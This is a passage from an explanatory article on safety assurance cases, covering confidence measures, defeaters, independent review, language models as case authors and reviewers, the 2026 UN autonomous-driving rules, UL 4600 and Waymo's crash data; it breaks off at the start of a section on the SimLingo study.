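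b = r/N, d = s/N and u = W/N.

The three always add up to 1. The constant W is usually 2 and controls how fast uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates.

Operating data come from safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to a claim and compared with a threshold. The idea comes from UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. In the paper's example, a car has to detect traffic cones at roadworks. The indicator counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a video frame. Every ten frames, the method turns the counts into an opinion about the indicator, ω_SPI, and uses it to update the opinion about the claim, ω:

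new ω = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI).

The operator ⊕ pools the old and new evidence. The operator ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so evidence of violations becomes a challenge to the claim. The operator ⊠ then moves some of the claim's belief into disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. Herd and Heinemann make the amount moved proportional to the evidence of violations. The simplest such rule, used below, moves a share of belief equal to the indicator's disbelief.

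Suppose 36 tests support a claim and 2 contradict it. With W = 2, the opinion is b = 0.90, d = 0.05 and u = 0.05. The next ten frames contain two violations.

1. The indicator's opinion is b = 8/12 = 0.667, d = 2/12 = 0.167 and u = 2/12 = 0.167.
2. Pooling the evidence gives 44 observations in favour and 4 against, so b = 0.88, d = 0.08 and u = 0.04.
3. The penalty moves 0.167 × 0.88 = 0.147 from belief to disbelief. The new opinion is b = 0.733, d = 0.227 and u = 0.04.

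Ten clean frames would have raised belief only from 0.90 to 0.92. After the violations, nine clean sets of ten frames are needed to bring belief back to 0.90. Ordinary Bayesian updating has no such penalty and would stop at the second step. Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from it because a violation may require immediate action, while an uneventful second of driving is weak evidence of safety.

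In driving-simulator tests of the method, belief fell when the detector missed cones, apparently because some cones hid others, and then recovered slowly. Belief rose during an error-free stretch, and considerable uncertainty remained after a short night drive. These results show that the belief and uncertainty values move in the intended directions, but not that a belief of 0.9 corresponds to any particular accident rate.

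### Rising confidence in a flawed argument

The main objection to such figures is that any flaw in the underlying argument also affects them. If the depot moves its fence and nobody updates the map, the robot's position readings may remain perfect. Each day without a position error then raises confidence in the claim about position, which in turn raises the apparent confidence in the top claim, that the robot stays inside the fence. The top claim is now false, but more position data cannot reveal the mistake.

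The indicator may also measure something other than the claim. In tests before the drive, the cone detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or about 96%. If it later missed 40% of the cones in every frame, it would still never violate the indicator, because the threshold is half, so belief in its good performance would keep rising.

The number of observations also overstates the evidence, because the method assumes that separate sets of frames are independent, which is doubtful on one stretch of road. At ten frames a second, one clean minute would add 600 favourable observations to the 38 tests above and raise belief from 0.90 to 0.994. Herd and Heinemann plan to relax the independence assumption. Their indicator also took the true number of cones from the simulator. A car on a real road would need another source for that number, perhaps a second sensor with its own errors.

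The NASA measure avoids part of the objection because it estimates the aircraft's position directly rather than calculating confidence from the structure of an argument. But people still chose the 2-metre limit, the training data and the 30% threshold, and a mistake in any of these would affect the result.

Engineers can also monitor the weak points of the argument. In work that Herd and Heinemann describe, Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy start from possible challenges to each claim and work out which indicators would provide evidence of them during operation. For the depot robot, one challenge is that the map is out of date, which a sensor that detects the physical fence could reveal. Daniel Ratiu and colleagues propose further indicators to check whether the original ones are working. Both approaches help monitoring catch more problems, but someone must first identify the challenges.

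A fall in confidence is easier to use than a rise, because a violation is a reason to slow down or investigate even if the rest of the argument is poor. Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators could add human supervision or restrict where a vehicle drives when disbelief passes a set limit, and could require the drop in confidence to persist so that the system doesn't keep switching back and forth. A clean record supports only what the indicators measure, so people need to re-examine the argument before using a rise in confidence to justify a higher speed or a larger operating domain.

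## How a case is reviewed and how much confidence it earns

Before the depot robot goes faster or works in a larger yard, somebody other than its makers should read the whole argument and decide whether to accept it. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assign developers the job of building a safe system and providing true and compelling reasons to believe it is safe. The outside assessor reviews those reasons without reconstructing them, but may commission additional analyses.

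Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter form of the assurance case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto that introduced it, observed that existing cases had worked well for traditional critical systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. It calls for an explanation in ordinary language, tighter logic, and a systematic search for reasons the case might be wrong.

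### Reading a case from the top

A reviewer should first ask whether the top claim is the one that matters for the decision. The robot's top claim covers only escape from the yard, so a manager worried about crushed feet should not accept the robot on that basis, even if the argument is perfect.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of check validation and distinguish it from three verification tasks: checking that the specification meets the requirements, that the finished system meets the specification, and that anything extra in the system does no harm. In principle, people can do verification with perfect accuracy. Validation, however, depends on knowing the world the system will work in, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider assumptions about that world among the most error-prone parts of engineering.

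Reviewers next examine the steps of the argument. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Assurance 2.0 requires every step to be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if all the claims below it are true. It also allows only a few kinds of step, such as dividing a claim into parts or making a vague claim precise. Software can then check validity from the shape of the diagram. Everything must connect to a single top claim, and every branch must end in evidence, a labelled assumption or a doubt that someone has accepted.

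People must judge whether a case is sound, and much of that judgement concerns side claims. A case that deals with hazards one by one needs a side claim that all the hazards have been found and considered in combination. If one was missed, the top claim may be false even though everything written beneath it is true.

Assurance 2.0 treats an inductive step, such as the one from the robot's position survey to sub-claim 1, as either a fallacy or a sign that a sub-claim is missing. An author could add the sub-claim that the 200 survey points include the worst places in the yard under the worst conditions. Adding it doesn't reduce the uncertainty, but it gives a reviewer a specific statement to challenge.

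Evidence also needs two separate claims. One describes what somebody measured, such as "the device cut power within 0.2 seconds in every bench test". The other states what the measurement is useful for, such as "the device always cuts power within 0.2 seconds". A reviewer should ask how likely the same test report would be if the useful claim were false. One measure of this is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)],

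where C is the useful claim, E is the measured result and ¬C means that the claim is false.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time. A pass is therefore only about three times as likely from a correct program, and it raises confidence in the program from 98.5% before testing to 99.5%. The weak point is the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right. Insisting on a specification that is easy to test lowers an incorrect program's chance of passing to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the numbers are "plucked from the air", but a reviewer can ask of any test report how much more likely a correct program was to pass than an incorrect one.

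### Defeaters

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) divides defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt, into three kinds. The table applies them to the depot robot with its original satellite receiver.

| Kind | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | A loaded robot slid 1.1 metres on the painted lines by the gate, so it does not always stop within 0.8 metres |
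| Undermining | Evidence | The timer on the test bench ran slow, so the log of cut-off times may be wrong |
| Undercutting | Reasoning | The surveyors worked in an empty yard, so their readings do not show how accurate the receiver is among parked lorries |

These categories come from eliminative argumentation, a method in which confidence grows as people remove reasons for doubt. If the doubt is that a timer may be slow, a single check of the timer may remove it, but another hundred bench tests will not. The case's author challenges each claim, then challenges the answer, and continues until no credible doubt remains on that branch. The method's weakness is that nobody knows how many doubts are missing from the list. Counting eliminated defeaters can also mislead, because eliminating three serious ones may justify more confidence than eliminating 50 trivial ones.

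In Assurance 2.0, reviewers use defeaters to decide when a review can stop. The argument must be indefeasible, which means that its authors have considered objections so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. Doubts may remain if they are too small to matter. This standard is demanding, and people still have to judge which objections are credible. Bloomfield and Rushby also require a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which favours designs whose safety does not depend on a neural network.

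Reviewers can look for defeaters in several ways. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops on their Dstl-sponsored templates, with people from the defence ministry and outside experts from the United States and Germany. They also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes counter-cases as a way to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what you already believe.

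#### One doubt from start to finish

The defeater about the empty yard shows how a doubt can change a case. The cut-off limit is 2 metres from the fence. The original case allows 0.5 metres of that distance for position error, 0.3 for travel and 0.8 for braking.

1. A reviewer states the doubt in a form that somebody can test. The metal side of a lorry can reflect satellite signals and push the position error above 0.5 metres, and the surveyors worked on a Sunday, when there were no lorries.
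2. The makers repeat the survey at the 40 points nearest the loading bays, with lorries in place. The largest error is 1.1 metres. Sub-claim 1 is false, and the robot could stop 0.2 metres beyond the fence.
3. The depot installs bollards that keep lorries well away from the fence. The surveyors then measure 200 points along the fence with the loading bays full, and no error exceeds 0.5 metres.
4. The reviewer challenges the repair, because lorries also park on the public road just outside the fence. With a lorry there, the error reaches 0.7 metres.
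5. The makers weaken sub-claim 1 to allow an error of 0.8 metres. The worst case is now 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.9 metres, so the robot still stops inside the fence, with 0.1 metres to spare.
6. A crane or an unusual group of vehicles might still cause a larger error. The makers record this as a residual doubt, estimate its likelihood and consequences, and ask the depot's manager whether the risk is acceptable.

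The margin has shrunk from 0.4 metres to 0.1, but the new figure is better supported than the old one. The record also includes the reason for the bollards, which matters if someone later wants to remove them to make room for another loading bay.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by risk. A doubt that poses too much risk by itself doesn't count as residual, and the makers have to deal with it. Smaller doubts can add up. For example, a team might accept 10 unresolved warnings from a program that checks code, but not 100.

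*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) finds that authors describe defeaters inconsistently and that reviewers have difficulty assessing them. It proposes a standard card for each defeater. In two case studies from different industries, the cards exposed hidden assumptions and gaps in reasoning.

### How confidence combines

A case can contain many well-supported claims and still leave considerable doubt about the top one. Suppose the top claim depends on ten sub-claims all being true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the reviewer doesn't know how they are related, only 50% confidence is guaranteed, because the ten 5% doubts might never overlap and would then add up to 50%. At the other extreme, if all ten are always true or false together, confidence in the top claim is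 95%.

With c for the confidence in each claim and d = 1 − c for the doubt, the two calculations are

independent claims: c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

guaranteed minimum: 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ), or zero if the doubts add up to more than 1.

These figures measure belief in an argument, not how often a system fails, though conservative Bayesian inference can start from such a belief.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both calculations to part of a safety case about the misuse of an AI model for cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but 95% confidence in its main claim required 99.3% confidence in each. They thought this would be very hard to achieve, especially where a component depends on predicting the future, and expected a whole case to be harder still.

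Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both formulas but no longer recommend them for general use. With either formula, the calculated confidence falls at every level of the argument, largely regardless of its content. In their 2025 method, the formula depends on why the parent claim has several sub-claims. The table applies each formula to three sub-claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Relationship between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
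|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts and subtract from 1 | At least 0.55 |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before, with confidences of 0.90, then 0.89, then 0.95 if the earlier ones are true | Multiply these confidences | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% | Take the weighted average | 0.865 |
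| All remove largely the same doubts about the parent claim | Take the highest confidence | At least 0.90 |
| Each independently removes doubts about the parent claim | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.997 |

The results range from 0.55 to 0.997, so choosing the wrong relationship can matter far more than misjudging a sub-claim by a few percentage points. A reviewer should therefore check the reason for the formula before the arithmetic.

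In one of Barrett and colleagues' examples, the parent claim is that a developer takes a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer has to detect new attacks within a day, update the safety case within five days of detection, and take the system offline within one more day. Barrett and colleagues estimated the confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. The corresponding doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% add up to 115%, so adding them guarantees no minimum confidence in the parent claim. But each step begins only if the previous one has succeeded, so Bloomfield and Rushby regard the product of the three confidences, about 22%, as exact.

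Their method can also produce odd results. In one example, reviewers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, which gives 99.5% confidence. The reviewers are only 90% sure of that independence, so they multiply by 0.9, which gives 89.6%. Testing alone gave 95%, so the extra evidence appears to weaken the case. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that diversity adds little when independence is doubtful. A more sensible fallback would be 95%, the higher of the two confidences, because doubts about independence are no reason to discard the test results.

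### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) had already shown that plausible formulas can give implausible answers. They examined 12 techniques from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, which model how uncertain statements depend on each other. Six used theories of evidence, including methods related to the subjective logic used to update confidence during operation, and one used weighted averages. Where possible, they reproduced each technique's original example and then altered it, keeping the inventors' rules and weights so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique.

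They found counterexamples for nine of the techniques. They couldn't test the other three, because two had no reproducible example and the third's example wasn't suitable for altering.

Several counterexamples show how averaging confidence can mislead. If a reviewer is 99% confident that engineers have dealt with each of 19 hazards but only 10% confident about the twentieth, the average is almost 95%, even though the twentieth hazard could kill someone. How an author divides the argument can also change the result. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten smaller claims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

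In another counterexample, Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.01%, but one technique's estimate of confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. A reviewer who is almost certain that the list is incomplete should be far less confident that the system is safe.

The inventors offered little evidence that their techniques worked. Most gave only an illustrative example, and just two techniques had any empirical assessment. In one study, 31 master's students judged steps of an argument. Their judgements differed from the technique's results by roughly one category on a five-point scale, about as much as the students' own judgements varied when repeated. But the researchers had used the same data to set the technique's parameters, so the comparison was not an independent test. In the other study, 21 safety experts watched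 a presentation and answered a survey. Thirteen agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but opinions based on a presentation are weak evidence that the technique gives right answers.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples do not affect their new method, because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. Reviewers would reject a sub-claim held at 10%, so an average could never mask it. In the hazard-list example, their method multiplies by confidence in the list, so the result would fall to 0.009%. They call the claim-splitting example contrived, since each smaller piece of evidence should justify less confidence.

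The reply is convincing for the extreme examples but less so for a sub-claim held at 70% confidence, which one reviewer might accept as true and another might reject. The method also relies on assessors to lower their confidence when somebody splits a claim, and nobody has shown that they do so reliably. Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, and answering their counterexamples does not replace either.

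Reviewers can still use numbers to compare two versions of a case or find the sub-claim where more evidence would help most, even if they don't believe that a final figure of 89.6% is accurate. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to produce, but thought that estimating them improved the safety case.

### Evidence on whether cases work

In the best-known failure of a safety case, the case for the Nimrod aircraft missed a fatal danger of the kind it was meant to find. The Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave's official report of 2009, found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and that writing the case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, which wrote the case, left 40% of the hazards without proper mitigation and another 30% unclassified. The defence contractor QinetiQ, which was meant to give independent advice, supported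 the work without reading BAE's reports properly.

The Nimrod Review shows that an organisation can have a safety case, a diagram and an independent adviser without anyone examining the hazards properly. Because it is a detailed investigation of one failure, it cannot show how often safety cases fail or how many accidents they have prevented.

Other researchers have looked for bad reasoning in cases not linked to an accident. William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease reported in 2006 that they had found fallacies in three real safety arguments, and used these to build a list of common errors for authors and reviewers. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) analysed publicly available cases and sorted the defeaters into themes, but left user testing to future work. Both studies found weaknesses in published arguments, but a safe system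 can have a badly argued case, so these weaknesses do not show that the systems were unsafe. The findings also may not hold for confidential cases, which may differ from public ones.

NASA also sponsored a broader review by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill, published in 2017. They surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, then set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits of assurance cases. Such a review can explain how a case might help, for example by making engineers state their assumptions, but it can't measure the size of the effect. This is because practitioners may overrate the methods they use, and companies that adopt safety cases often change other practices at the same time.

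There is still little controlled evidence about assurance cases. A direct experiment would need many teams to build similar systems, some with an assurance case and some without, and accidents are too rare to serve as the outcome. An easier experiment would be to plant known flaws in a set of cases and compare how many of them reviewers find using different methods. If reviewers using defeaters found 14 of 20 planted flaws and those using a checklist found 8, that would be useful evidence even without accident data.

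### Independent reviewers and who pays them

People who have spent years on a system have reasons to believe it is safe, and they may not notice what their argument leaves out. Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers from outside the developer whose explicit goal is to find flaws. In one technique that Graydon and Holloway examined, reviewers judge both how sufficient and how insufficient each piece of evidence is, to counteract confirmation bias. Its inventors reported encouraging preliminary experience but no controlled test.

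A reviewer whom developers choose and pay may lose customers by rejecting too many cases. But paying the reviewer from another source does not guarantee a good review. QinetiQ worked for the defence ministry, not for BAE, and still failed to challenge BAE's work. Who chooses the reviewer may matter more than who pays. The Office for Nuclear Regulation recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, but those companies can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

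Britain is trying to build a market of outside reviewers for AI. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and estimated its economic value at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent firms are a relatively small part of that market. The department uses "assurance" broadly, for any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, so most of this work need not involve an assurance case.

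The roadmap promised a consortium to professionalise the market, a skills framework, a study of what information developers should share with reviewers, and a fund for new methods. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) puts the fund at £11 million. The consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, started work in June 2026, and one of its first tasks is to write a voluntary code of ethics. In *One year on*, the trade association techUK said the code, the skills framework and the study of information access were under way.

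Access to information may be the most important of these. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that, without clear guidance, companies may err on the side of withholding information. For example, a reviewer who sees only a summary of the robot's survey would not learn that the survey took place on a Sunday.

The voluntary code is a weaker safeguard because it doesn't change who hires reviewers or what happens to those who approve bad cases. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) adds that techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group, to represent the companies that build, buy and use AI. Those companies know what reviewers need to see, but they also have an interest in quick, cheap reviews.

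UKAS, the British accreditation body, is preparing to accredit organisations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how companies manage their AI work. The certificate covers the company's management, so a buyer still needs someone to examine the argument for the particular system.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models can write an assurance case, or a list of objections to one, in minutes. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), most projects that generate cases use Goal Structuring Notation and OpenAI's GPT models. In one approach, researchers write argument patterns as logical rules and ask the model to fill them in for a particular system. Other projects ask a model for objections, known as defeaters, often using the structure of eliminative argumentation. *LLMs as Judges* found no earlier work that automated the review of a case, and uses logical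 rules to guide a model through the review.

In 2024, Usman Gohar and colleagues tested CoDefeater, a method that uses language models to search for defeaters. On two systems, the models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones. Those models are now several generations old, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models would miss. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to judge the quality of a model's defeaters automatically.

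Measuring a model's accuracy at this task requires both the share of real defeaters it finds and the share of its suggestions that are real. Suppose a case has 20 real defeaters, and a model makes 100 suggestions that include 16 of them. The model has found 80% of the defeaters, but 84 of its suggestions are false alarms. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each suggestion, the work takes 25 hours, including 21 spent on false alarms. The four missed defeaters might also be the most dangerous. Nobody knows the total number of defeaters in a real case, so researchers have to use cases with known flaws to measure the share that a model finds.

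Barrett and colleagues propose using language models to estimate probabilities as well. They adapt the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise, with language models as the experts. Other people can rerun the procedure and read the reasoning, which is harder with a human panel. But the procedure can produce the same wrong estimate each time. Models trained on much of the same text may share a mistake, as two perception networks may misread the same scene, so agreement between five models is weaker evidence than agreement between five independent experts.

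The same problem arises when one model writes a case and a similar model reviews it. Fluent writing adds to the problem because readers can mistake a well-written justification for a well-supported one. Drafting with a model also takes little effort, which could make paperwork exercises like the Nimrod safety case more common. BAE's engineers at least had to spend time on the aircraft's hazards, whereas a company could now produce hundreds of pages without anyone thinking about a system's hazards.

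A model is also limited by the documents it receives. It could usefully suggest that lorries might reflect satellite signals, but if the survey report omits the day of the week, the model cannot discover that the yard was empty. The depot could use a model to propose defeaters and check that every claim has support. A person who understands the robot would still visit the yard on a working day, decide which doubts are serious and sign the review.

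## Safety cases for self-driving vehicles

Unlike the depot, which can choose who reviews its robot, a company that wants to sell driverless cars has to satisfy outside authorities. Many of them will soon judge its safety case against common international rules. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported.

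### The UN rules

The forum voted twice on the same requirements because its members belong to two treaties. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted on the rules, all in favour. That agreement lets companies sell autonomous vehicles made in one member country in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for such mutual recognition.

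The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. More than a fifth of them, or at least 13 countries, would have to object to block it, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027. The 1998 version is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Each country decides how much of it to put into national law. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a country that decides it can't adopt the regulation must explain why in writing.

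The rules explicitly require a safety case and set no single pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describes a comprehensive safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

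The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, went through the draft section by section in comments to NHTSA. The draft had three main parts for an authority to check before deployment:

| Subject | What the manufacturer provides | How the authority checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Processes for managing risks and suppliers throughout the system's life | An audit |
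| Testing | Results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, with evidence that the simulations are credible | An assessment of the test environments |
| Safety case | A description of the system, its safety concept, and claims, arguments and evidence | An assessment of the case, with confirmatory tests if the country wants them |

#### Who checks the case

In countries that use type approval, a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, often with help from an appointed technical service. Under Regulation No. 185, that authority judges the safety case. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after a problem appears. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the technical capacity to approve safety cases in advance. It adds that no country can yet assess them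 in the depth the draft proposed.

The carmakers would benefit from lighter reviews, but if they are right about authorities' capacity, mutual recognition makes the problem worse. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to countries that receive approved vehicles. Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. Dozens of countries could therefore depend on one authority's ability to find a flaw in the safety argument.

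The draft also required an independent review of the safety case. According to the carmakers' comments, it did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications the reviewer needs, or who is responsible if the reviewer approves a flawed case. The carmakers want companies to be allowed to use their own staff as reviewers, as long as they are organisationally separate from the developers. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants NHTSA to ensure that any safety case is independently assessed, because otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its system is safe enough.

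The carmakers also worry about lawsuits, because American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, and an opposing lawyer could present a recorded doubt as an admission. They ask for legal protection for internal safety analyses. Such protection could make it harder for injured people to prove their case, but without it, engineers may be reluctant to write down the defeaters that make a safety case useful.

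#### What happens in service

Once vehicles are on the road, manufacturers must monitor them and report to the authorities. The draft distinguished urgent notification of critical events, short-term reports on critical and significant events, and periodic reports on trends. Its reporting thresholds included any injury that needed medical attention and any damage that required a tow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that somebody who gets a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and that minor sensor damage can leave an autonomous car unable to drive and so require a tow.

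Consumer Reports asks for more detail in American crash reports, including whether the car was outside its operating domain, whether remote staff were helping, and how many miles the fleet had driven. Mileage matters most for comparing companies, because twenty crashes in 10 million miles is a rate 20 times higher than twenty crashes in 200 million miles.

Vehicles must also record safety-related data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a May 2026 proposal that specified images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. In the Uber crash, the radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, so a recording that started 7 seconds before the impact would have covered everything from detection to impact.

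Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so regulators are also considering measures of risky driving. The European Commission tested some on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, meaning it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But the drivers were human, and driverless cars may crash in different ways.

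The rules still have gaps. In September, Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a November guidance document covers the structure of the safety case, among other subjects, and is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently. China has published its own compulsory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. NHTSA is only updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and plans to take comments until July 2027.

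### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

UL 4600, the American standard that safety performance indicators come from, helps manufacturers decide what to include in the safety case for a whole vehicle. The standard, whose third edition dates from March 2023, requires a safety case and lists topics that the case must address, including the operating domain, human interaction, maintenance and changes after release. These lists can help developers notice omissions, such as what happens when a passenger leaves a door open, before a reviewer does.

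UL 4600 requires the developer to choose an acceptable level of risk and justify it. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. Its lists contain only what their writers thought of, and the developer remains responsible for hazards that nobody has identified before.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI inside the vehicle. It builds on two older standards, ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers dangers that arise when a system works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. A pedestrian detector that misses someone in a dark coat may have no such fault, so ISO 26262 alone would not address the danger. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI safety requirements, datasets, verification, the assurance argument for the AI and monitoring after release.

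Like AMLAS, the document leaves it to the developer to decide whether a detector needs an accuracy of 0.93 or 0.999, and how many images of unlit crossings are enough. Both depend on the rest of the vehicle, such as how early it has to brake and whether another sensor provides a backup. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO uses for documents it expects to revise or replace after a few years.

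ISO/TS 5083 falls between the two in scope and gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) lists the May 2025 edition as current. A manufacturer can use these documents to organise the evidence that an authority will ask for, but none of them replaces the authority's approval.

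### Waymo's case and its crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published the outline of its safety case. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò and colleagues (2023) give its top claim as the absence of unreasonable risk. The argument has three main branches, which correspond to three sources of hazard:

- Architecture: hazards from the vehicle's hardware and software, such as a failed sensor or brake.
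- Behaviour: hazards from how the system drives, such as pulling out in front of a cyclist.
- Operation: hazards that arise while running the service, such as a car that stops where a fire engine needs to pass.

Before releasing new software, Waymo considers several kinds of evidence together rather than using one acceptance criterion for the whole safety case. The evidence includes the predicted rate of collisions at different levels of severity and performance in simulated emergencies. One benchmark for the emergencies is a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. In 2022, Waymo reported that its system avoided 75% of the collisions in a set of reconstructed fatal crashes, compared with 62.5% for the model. The comparison depends on how realistic the simulation and the model are.

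Crash data provide a check on the predictions. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), written mostly by Waymo staff, compares the crash rates of Waymo's cars with those of human drivers. The Waymo data cover driving without a human behind the wheel through January 2025. The human benchmarks are for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

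The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). For intersection crashes in which an airbag inflated, the reduction was 91% (76% to 98%). There were also statistically significant reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than for human drivers.

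These results are strong for injury crashes, but they can't establish whether the death rate is lower. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so about 0.7 deaths would be expected over 56.7 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would not show that a fleet was safer than average. Waymo's cars have since driven much further, and the company updates the comparison on its website.

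Outsiders can check part of the evidence that Waymo's vehicles are safe. NHTSA publishes the crash reports that companies have to file, and Waymo publishes its mileage and methods, so other researchers can recalculate the crash rate or compare it with a different human benchmark. The benchmark is debatable because human drivers often don't report minor crashes, and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Outsiders can't independently verify the mileage or see most of the evidence inside the safety case, such as the complete set of simulations or the unresolved doubts that managers accepted before a release.

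The crash record also averages over several software versions and the places where Waymo chose to operate. Before a company enters a snowy city, it has no crash data from those streets, so it needs another argument that its cars can drive there.

### When one model does all the driving

Safety cases for self-driving cars are usually organized by the parts of the system. The makers set separate requirements for detecting pedestrians, predicting where they will go, and planning a path around them. They can test each part, and an action guard can compare the planned path with the world model.

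An end-to-end system uses a single learned model to turn sensor data into driving commands. The model may represent a pedestrian internally, but it need not produce a box around the pedestrian. Without one, engineers can't apply the 5-pixel requirement for a pedestrian detector. If the car fails to brake, they can't easily determine whether the model missed the pedestrian, misjudged where the pedestrian was going or chose the wrong response.

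Japan raised these problems with the UN working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan acknowledged that end-to-end systems can respond more flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. It was concerned that people have little insight into the model's decisions, that its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Investigators of the Uber crash could list each change in how the system classified Herzberg, but an end-to-end system might leave them only the camera images and the steering and braking commands.

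Japan proposed that the group identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and then consider amendments. The Netherlands instead suggested an audited management system for AI that would cover data, model development, changes and monitoring. This would avoid special tests of each product and renewed approval of model updates, which would be convenient for companies that update often. But, as with the draft aviation standard, a careful process doesn't guarantee a good model.

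#### The SimLingo study

SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, is an end-to-end system that can also comment on its driving. Yu and colleagues, whose two argument patterns appeared earlier, built their safety case for it in four steps:

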